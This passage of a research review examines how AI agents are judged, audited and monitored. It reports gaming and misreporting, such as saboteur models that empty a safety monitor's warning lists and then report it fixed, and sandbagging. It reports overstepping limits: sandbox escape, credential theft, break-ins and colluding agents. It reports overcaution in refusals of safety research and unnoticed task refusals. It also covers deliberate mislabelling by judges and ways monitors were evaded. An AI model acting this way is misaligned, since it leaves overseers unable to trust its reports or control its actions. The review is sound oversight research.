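The AI judge was almost as good as a human at recognizing whether a subgoal had been completed, but much worse at recognizing whether it was possible. Annotators marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in only 5.1%, and more reasoning made this bias stronger. These results concern task progress, not safety, but a safety judge also has to assess things that aren't visible on the screen, such as whether an action went beyond what the user had authorized.

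For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 coding-agent runs for breaches of set limits. Judge models agreed well with the annotators on simple questions, such as whether the agent had read files it shouldn't have. The models struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking all its actions across a long log. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that current frontier models also miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

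An AI judge can also detect a fault without anyone finding out. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic checks on their company's food-ordering agent. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the checks did not fail any of the conversations. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where a customer confirms the order. The rubric had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed also did not read the judge's scores.

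The zero is therefore the detection rate for the company's whole process. The model alone would have done better, but how much better is unclear because nobody reported how many of the 125 notes were right. The faults that the checks missed most often involved several turns. For example, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order. The confirmation looks fine to a judge that reads only the last turn.

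Some comparisons with humans can't show what judges miss. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had already flagged an error. This saves much work and shows how often flags are right, but it can't reveal faults in unflagged runs.

### A judge's error rate can expire

A developer might carefully measure a judge's accuracy on one version of an agent and reuse the result for the next. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this practice on coding agents whose patches had already been through the benchmark's tests. The judges saw only the patches. The more capable the agent, the more of its failed patches the judges accepted. In a follow-up with eight agent configurations, the average rank correlation between capability and wrongly accepted patches was 0.94. One plausible explanation is that a better agent's failures look more like successes.

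Correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on an old agent can give the wrong success rate for a new one. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of the old agent's working patches and 20% of its broken ones. If it accepts a share q of all patches, the true success rate should be (q − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2). The new agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge still accepts 90% of its working patches but now accepts 34% of its broken ones. The judge then accepts 0.9 × 60% + 0.34 × 40% = 67.6% of all patches, and the formula gives a success rate of 68%, eight points too high. In Li's main data, correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The study is observational and has a single author, and patches are much shorter than transcripts, but the result is still a good reason to measure a judge again on each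 new agent's output.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge could remove many false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. In the earlier example, a second judge with the same error rates would clear all but about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms and keep 90 of the 95 real flags. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be real. But if the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be real.

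Apollo Research measured how similar judges' mistakes are. Its researchers had a model insert failures, such as leaked passwords or deletions that the user hadn't authorized, into 2,904 sessions with coding agents. Sixteen judge models scored how serious each failure was. The researchers subtracted each judge's score from a reference score and correlated the differences between judges. A correlation of 0 would mean that two judges' errors are unrelated, while 1 would mean that they rise and fall together. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable correlation with one another.

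In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process that changed live data. The reference score was 8. The two GPT models each gave the session a 7, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each gave it a 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2. With a threshold of 7 for human review, a company using all three Claude models would not have had the session flagged by any of them.

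Combining judges from different companies raised the correlation with the reference ranking only slightly, from 0.90 for the best single judge to 0.92 for the best group of three. Apollo Research chose that group after seeing the results. The reference scores also came from language models, which had been told about the inserted failure. The researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the scores in 99. However, if all the models misjudged some kind of failure, their shared mistake would count as the right answer in this test.

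Mistakes may also become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Accurate models did so more often, as did models from the same developer. Using a different kind of system may not prevent shared mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialized grading models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors. However, the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention, in which case the judges would all have made the same "mistake" by reading it literally.

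These experiments compare judges with each other, but a safety claim depends more on whether the judge shares the mistakes of the agent it is judging, which is harder to measure. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the judge will approve the breach. Kaddour and colleagues' small test of whether models favour their own patches doesn't settle this, because it didn't include long transcripts.

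Judges may also give false labels deliberately. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, so they show that deliberate mislabelling can happen but not how often. Asking the same model again would give little protection, since it might have the same reason to mislabel.

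### Debate

Researchers hope that a weak judge could supervise a stronger system by watching two strong models debate, with one defending an answer and the other attacking it. If the defender claims that an agent never broke its instructions in 13 million tokens, the opponent can quote the passage where the agent did, and the judge has to read only that passage. If the fault is spread over the run, the debaters argue over smaller and smaller parts of the claim until the judge can check one directly. Halving the transcript 15 times would leave about 400 tokens.

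In 2018, Irving and colleagues published a mathematical result behind this hope, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes it. The result applies to a judge limited to polynomial time, whose work can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With optimal play, a debate lets this judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than what the judge could answer alone.

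"Optimal play" is a demanding assumption. One debater must be able to find the fault and gain by revealing it, and the judge must decide the final small point correctly. If both debaters run on the same model and miss the same fault, neither will raise it. The transcript must also contain the evidence.

An opponent is necessary because a single persuasive adviser can mislead a judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments on "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Stronger advisers made judges more likely to agree with them and less accurate.

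Debate has mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested it on code and logic tasks that a program could verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. It had no effect in two pairings of models, where the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

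In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The two judges started out about equally accurate, so a developer couldn't have predicted from their initial accuracy which judge would benefit from debate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge and lowered it by about 3% for two stronger ones. Debate may therefore work least well when the gap between judge and system is largest, which is the case it was meant for. None of these gains were measured in agent runs of hundreds of steps.

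### Breaking a judgement into parts

Researchers have tried judging agents' actions by decomposition, which means splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) had a judge approve or reject an agent's actions before they took effect, in groups of different sizes. With one action at a time, the judge caught 77% of bad cases and wrongly rejected 42% of clean ones. With eight at a time, it caught 97% but rejected 94% of the clean ones. The gap between the two rates was widest, at 60 percentage points, with two actions at a time. This judge had too little context when it saw a single action and too much to assess when it saw eight.

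False alarms also add up when a judge checks a long run in small parts. If it checks 500 parts separately and wrongly flags each clean part 0.1% of the time, about 39% of clean runs will get at least one flag. The judge can also miss a fault that lies in the relation between steps, as with the authentication token that OpenAI's agent split in two.

*OSWorld-Pro* avoided this by asking the judge separate questions about each subgoal while showing it the whole run. This only works if the run fits into a single request, and Wang and colleagues could do this only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, because the others rejected requests with hundreds of screenshots. The average request was about 145,000 tokens long. The research run that Pilditch and colleagues analyzed was about 90 times longer, so a judge would have to read it in pieces or rely on a summary.

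## Audits tried on models known to be unsafe

Alignment audits check whether a model itself has harmful or unintended tendencies, whereas reviewers and judge models look for faults in particular pieces of work. Developers run these audits before release. When auditors find nothing, either the model has no such tendencies or the auditors missed them, and the audit alone can't show which.

Researchers can test an audit by deliberately training a harmful tendency into a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the tendency is. Because the researchers know what they trained in, they can check whether the auditors found it. Repeating this with many models would give the audit's detection rate, and including harmless models would give its false-alarm rate. But each case requires training and auditing a whole model, which is much harder than planting a bug in a transcript, so these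 experiments are very small.

### The 2025 auditing game

The method began with a blind auditing game at Anthropic in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, on fictional documents about the reward models that score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models make 52 errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded Haiku for exploiting 47 of these errors and trained it not to reveal what it was doing when questioned.

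The model also began to exploit the other five errors, which nobody had rewarded it for. When it read a news article about a new error, it sometimes exploited that one too. Marks and colleagues concluded that it had learned a general objective to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They needed this check because trainers can't choose what a model learns from the behaviour they reward. If the model had only learned 47 separate habits, the researchers would have graded the auditors against a "hidden objective" that was wrong.

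Four teams then investigated the model. Two could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model's weights, training data | Yes | 10 |
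| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | More than 70 |

The successful teams all found the fictional documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in one part of the training data. Team 1's only active member gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which internal features the sentence activated, and found one about errors in reward models. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies and let the model continue. After hundreds of samples, the team noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data.

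Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. It couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd habit directly, a question that the training data would have settled. Marks and colleagues believe that Team 4 could have succeeded, because the model lists all 52 errors when someone asks about the Oxford study. But to ask about it, the team would have had to know that the study existed.

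This result suggests that auditors need access to the training data, but access probably helped more in this game than it usually would, because the data contained documents that explicitly described the fault. If a harmful tendency comes from millions of ordinary training examples, there may be no such document to find. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, so access may not explain the whole difference in their results.

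### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The researchers used a lightweight version of the audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

The researchers made each saboteur by instructing a model to sabotage the company and recording its replies. They then trained another copy on those replies with the instruction removed, so that it learned to sabotage without being told. The instruction was to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to be subtle for the other two. One of the subtle saboteurs was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic over its conduct. The researchers trained both benign models on internal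 company knowledge, and trained one of them also on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

An automated agent called Petri put the models into simulated situations, using about 700 different starting instructions, and produced about 2,100 transcripts with scores and summaries. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. That is less than four seconds per transcript, so he had to rely on Petri's scores to choose what to read.

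Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

On its own, Petri exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always scored and summarized the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its overall report omitted this evidence and the averages barely reflected it. For example, if 395 transcripts average 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour and another five show blatant sabotage scored at 10, the overall average is still only 2.1. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A developer who publishes only average audit scores could miss a dangerous model even though its own software had flagged the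 evidence.

In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, a saboteur correctly refused an employee's unauthorized request to release a model, so a judge that looked only at its actions would have passed the transcript. But in its reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered that refusing might earn it trust if the request was a test.

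Treutlein and colleagues call these saboteurs "overt" because nobody had trained them to hide from an audit. All three sometimes did things that could not have been honest mistakes, so one clear example was enough to incriminate them. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to catch them. A model that only worked slightly below its ability would leave no single incriminating transcript, and the researchers have not seen their automated agents investigate that kind of fault effectively.

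The test was harder than a real audit in one way, because the benign models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. One benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their average scores alone.

Even if an audit catches all three saboteurs it is tested on, its detection rate remains very uncertain. An audit with a true detection rate of only 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is an overt saboteur, and the audit clears it, that chance falls to about 0.5% with a detection rate of 90%, but only to about 3% with a rate of 37%.

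### A model that learned to cheat

Treutlein and colleagues planted a fault they had chosen, but later in 2026 Anthropic researchers created only the conditions in which a fault could develop. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments where they knew a model could get rewards by cheating. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was meant to show what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating in training.

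Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and then did worse things in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack, so the training is a likely cause.

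Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers also found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the current task. An auditor who tested only for those dangers would have found no evidence that the model was unsafe.

Apollo Research has said that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus from production models. Anthropic's account largely supports this, since one of the researchers wrote that normal behavioural evaluations make it very hard to see that the model is misaligned. But the simulated attacks did expose the misalignment, so the standard evaluations failed because they tested the wrong situations. Some of the simulations copied real incidents from earlier in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four cases that year of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to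 real systems. The designers of those simulations already knew what kind of misconduct to look for, which an auditor working before the incidents would have had to anticipate.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A model may also behave well in an audit because it recognizes that it is being audited. This is called evaluation awareness, and it is the main reason a clean result may not carry over to real use.

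Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real sessions, but recognizes a fraction r of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Recognized tests weaken the rule of three just as missed faults do, so n clean tests give an upper bound of 3/(n(1 − r)) on p. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognizes none of them, 1% if it recognizes 90%, and 10% if it recognizes 99%. If it recognizes every test, clean tests put no bound on p, however many are run.

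The simplest way to estimate r is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, using a simulation where an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and models from other companies did so in at most 2.

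Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion did not noticeably improve its behaviour. Perhaps a model is less careful when it takes a situation for fiction. If so, evaluation awareness could make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer. But the comparison is weak evidence because there were so few runs, and the model may have been suspicious in the other 8 without saying so.

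Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show how hard these counts are to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that, on one measure, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while Petri's data suggested the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also reported significant evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

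A count of such remarks can therefore fall because a model recognizes fewer tests or because it mentions them less often. The count can also rise for unrelated reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

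Researchers can also look for suspicion in a model's internal activity. According to the same summary, they found signs of it in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts from the main behavioural tests. If r were 29% in every kind of test, the upper bound on p would rise by a factor of only 1.4. But the internal measure may miss some cases, and a model is probably more likely to recognize a test that offers it a dramatic opportunity to do harm. A model may also suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion.

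METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected that there was more.

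Anthropic has since become more cautious. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* accepts that researchers may underestimate how consistently models recognize tests and how well they understand the company's monitoring, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In the report, Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had still rated overall alignment risk as very low and called the model the company's most aligned yet on its automated audit.

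### Making tests harder to recognize

A model can recognize a test from its surroundings, such as a fake file system, or from the task itself. The UK AI Security Institute has made progress only on the surroundings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The institute had improved the software that simulates the company. When it ran ordinary tasks in that software, the models couldn't reliably tell those runs from records of real use.

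But UK AISI reports that, when asked, the models could still reliably distinguish its alignment tests from harmless real use. Better software can't fix this, because a test for sabotage has to include an opportunity for sabotage, and ordinary work rarely presents such a clear one. The result may overstate the problem, since a model that can spot a test when asked might not think of it unprompted.

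None of the four models sabotaged the research, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to work on certain safety research tasks, citing concerns about the direction of the research. Refusing openly isn't sabotage, but those runs can't show what the models would have done if they had accepted the work. UK AISI has since expanded its tests and reports using them on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

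In its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes several attempts to deal with the same problem. Petri can now give the model real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of the company's code and records of real sessions. Anthropic thinks this makes the tests more realistic but hasn't measured by how much.

Anthropic also tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity related to recognizing a test, weakened them, and ran the tests again. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the model had been hiding a strong tendency to deceive whenever it noticed a test, weakening its awareness might have exposed it. But the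 company concedes that it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably reveal such a tendency, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests.

A planted-fault test could supply that evidence. Researchers would train a model to misbehave only when it believes it is in real use, then see whether weakening its awareness of being tested makes it misbehave. Hua and colleagues have published some support for the technique in general, but Anthropic says nobody has shown that it applies to these tests.

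Anthropic relies most on records of its own staff using a model before release. These records come from real use rather than tests. But staff mostly give the model ordinary work, so the records may contain none of the strange or extreme situations in which a rare tendency would show.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score counts as evidence of safety. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks a model might sandbag to improve its chances of release, to reduce the monitoring it faces, or because a person told it to.

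Sandbagging is hard to detect because each deliberate failure looks like a genuine one, so auditors have to compare averages. Suppose a model could solve 70% of a set of tasks but deliberately solves only 65%. Auditors would need about 1,400 attempts by this model, and another 1,400 by an otherwise identical model that was trying its best, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Researchers who train a model to sandbag can compare it with the version they kept from before that training, but auditors in a real audit have no second model that is known to be trying its best.

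There is little evidence so far. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic instructed an older Claude model to show ten quirks, and an automated auditor working alone found seven. One of the three it missed was a passive kind of sandbagging on research, which Anthropic says can be mistaken for ordinary weakness. Anthropic also says that monitoring of internal use of Claude Opus 5 revealed no sandbagging. If that monitoring is as prone to missing passive sandbagging as the automated auditor was, this finding rules out only blatant cases.

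### How much a few planted faults can show

Anthropic's April assessment also summarizes how its audits have done on models with known faults.

| Models with a known fault | Auditor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One with a hidden objective | People, with various tools | 1 of 1 (by three of four teams) |
| Ten told to show a quirk | Automated agent alone | 7 of 10 |
| Four that became misaligned in realistic training | Automated agent, then a brief human review | 4 of 4 |
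| Three overt saboteurs | Automated agent and one person | 3 of 3 |
| One chosen to be difficult for an audit to detect | Anthropic's audit process | 0 of 1 |

The model in the last row introduced bugs into code only under particular conditions, which the audit did not recreate. Anthropic considers these conditions plausible in real use, although they don't arise in its current internal work. An audit that finds no problems might therefore be accurate for how staff use a model today, but not after the company gives the model a new tool. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use does detect this model's bad behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on the audit alone.

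Leaving out the automated agent's solo attempts, the audits detected eight of nine unsafe models. The nine weren't a random sample, because researchers chose which faults to plant and the four models from realistic training were variants of one another. Even if they had been, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%. The human review of those four variants also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models. An auditor who raised the alarm at any concerning behaviour would therefore have flagged all eight models in that review.

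Planted-fault tests of Anthropic's monitors show that the result can depend heavily on which fault is planted. One monitor flagged all three overt saboteurs. A METR researcher then spent three weeks trying to get past the company's monitoring, and the best strategy nearly always evaded the monitor it targeted. Run length made a smaller difference. On an internal set of bad transcripts, an early version of the targeted monitor caught 81% when 200,000 harmless tokens came first and 77% when 400,000 did. The current version caught 87% at both lengths.

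Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because they leave traces of how researchers made them, such as the fictional documents in the 2025 game. Treutlein and colleagues suspect their own experiment left such a trace too. In it, Petri got the saboteurs to state their goals by starting their replies for them and by reading their reasoning. This method may work only on models trained the way these were, although Bowman also found clear acts of sabotage without it.

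Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its objective secret, whereas a model that developed a bad tendency by accident might reveal it when asked. Hacker-Opus is probably the closest of these models to a natural case, because its worst behaviour grew out of ordinary training environments. But Anthropic had deliberately collected 80 environments it knew were flawed, and a normal training run would presumably contain fewer, spread among many sound ones. The resulting tendency might be weaker and appear in fewer situations where an auditor could find it.

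## What deployed systems have shown

Audits try to predict how a model will behave. After deployment, its developer can look at what it does on real tasks, and at far more of them than any test includes. How much this adds to a safety claim depends on how much of that work someone checks. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published information about how they check the agents their own staff use.

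### How much people see

Both companies rely on offline monitoring, in which a judge model reads transcripts after the agent has acted and people review some of those it flags. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research worked out how few transcripts people review. Apollo has tested monitors for both companies.

The estimate for Anthropic combines figures from two company documents. A post on the pace of AI development reports about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. The August 2026 *Risk Report* reports that people review about 50 a week. If 100,000 is between 0.1% and 0.2% of all transcripts, the weekly total is between 50 million and 100 million.

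| Stage at Anthropic | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| All transcripts (inferred) | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by the monitor | about 100,000 |
| Reviewed by a person | about 50 |

People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every one to two million overall. The second figure is an estimate, because Anthropic doesn't publish the total and the two documents may describe different weeks. It also covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so it doesn't show how much of customers' conversations anyone reviews. A commentary on the *Risk Report* at ai.rud.is (2026) gives the same figure of 50 and explains that a second stage of software removes apparent false alarms before human review.

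OpenAI's figure comes from its March 2026 account of how it monitors internal coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues infer from that account that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions went on to further review. This is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the two aren't really comparable because OpenAI's figure covers only coding, comes from several months earlier, and leaves out the settings that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

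Most transcripts are presumably harmless, and even 50 reviews a week might be enough if the monitor and filter were nearly perfect, but the review rate alone can't show whether they are.

### What a random sample would add

Suppose 10 of the 50 transcripts reviewed in one week contain real misconduct. The company knows about those 10, but it doesn't know how many more are among the 99,950 flagged transcripts that nobody read, or among those the monitor never flagged. If there were 100 million unflagged transcripts and one in 10,000 were bad, there would be 10,000 more bad transcripts every week, and the reviewers would still see the same 50.

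In a random sample, a transcript's chance of being read doesn't depend on the monitor's assessment of it. If Anthropic's reviewers spent all their time on random unflagged transcripts, they would read 2,600 in a year. If they found nothing bad, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of bad transcripts at about 0.12%. Out of 100 million transcripts a week, about 115,000 could still be bad. If the reviewers noticed only 45% of faults, like the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the bound would be 0.26%.

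A random sample of 2,600 transcripts can't rule out rare disasters, but it could reveal a common fault that the monitor doesn't detect. If 1% of transcripts contained such a fault, about 26 in the sample would have it, and even mediocre reviewers would probably notice some of them.

The company could also sample the flagged transcripts that the filter discards. If reviewers read 300 of these at random and found no real misconduct, at most about 1% of the discarded transcripts would contain any, or about 1,000 a week. Reading 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need six weeks for this check.

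### The reviewers behind the monitor

Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors by planting failures in transcripts. But Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. They quote Anthropic's admission that it had not extensively evaluated its human review or the AI summaries that come before it, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

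GovAI finds that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct.

These gaps matter because they compound. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of sessions, the monitor flags 87% of the bad ones it reads, the filter keeps half of those flags, and reviewers recognize 45% of the bad transcripts they receive. The whole process then catches 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.50 × 0.45, or about 18%, of bad sessions. Of these rates, Anthropic has measured only the 87%, for one monitor on one set of transcripts. In this example, a developer who quoted that figure alone would overstate the overall detection rate almost fivefold.

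There are some signs that reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes people who checked training environments that automated monitors had flagged for possible cheating. They sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. A news report on Webull describes another lapse, in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Neither case gives a detection rate.

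Review can also come too late. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic's reviews almost always take place within a week of the session. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reviewers who handle 50 a week would need almost two years.

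### What Anthropic's audits had not predicted

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The incidents spanned seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

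Anthropic audited its models before release, but writes that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It had already seen milder forms of both tendencies that it blames for the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. For example, Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

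The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and contained conflicting signs about whether it was real. A model that behaves well on solvable tasks may behave differently after many hours on an impossible one.

Anthropic had one weak warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, and only one had training environments that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and the evaluations were too imprecise to show whether it mattered. Employees also found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out those environments was a mistake.

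Anthropic has since added three kinds of simulated test. One is a hacking exercise whose only solution is out of bounds, another is a set of tasks that can't be completed without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, and the third is a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. No production model carried out the attack in the third test, although Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic had trained to cheat, did. The other two gave these results:

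| Model | Runs with severe harm in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newer models did better, but these percentages don't predict how often they would cause harm in use. The automated auditor tries to provoke misconduct, and nobody knows how often real work creates such conditions. In the hacking exercise, the newer models caused severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also designed the tests after the incidents, so a good result is better evidence against a repeat of those incidents than against a new kind of failure. The company expects that other gaps remain, and is adapting its audits to cover runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

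Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught them reliably, but Anthropic had built them in response to these incidents. An offline monitor designed mainly to detect sabotage flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the model's behavior. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Giving a monitor more of the transcript can therefore make it less accurate.

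### Reconstructing an attack by 1,200 agents

Anthropic based its third test on an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

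To understand this, investigators have to match posts to the agents that wrote and read them, and put the events from all the transcripts in order. A single transcript may show that the agent followed a suggestion from the board, but not who wrote the suggestion, what the author knew or how many others followed it. Reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, not including the agents' own transcripts.

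It is also unclear whether to count such an event as one failed evaluation or as 700 failures among 1,200 agents. The agents influenced each other, so a developer can't apply the rule of three to the 500 that didn't join as if they were independent clean tests.

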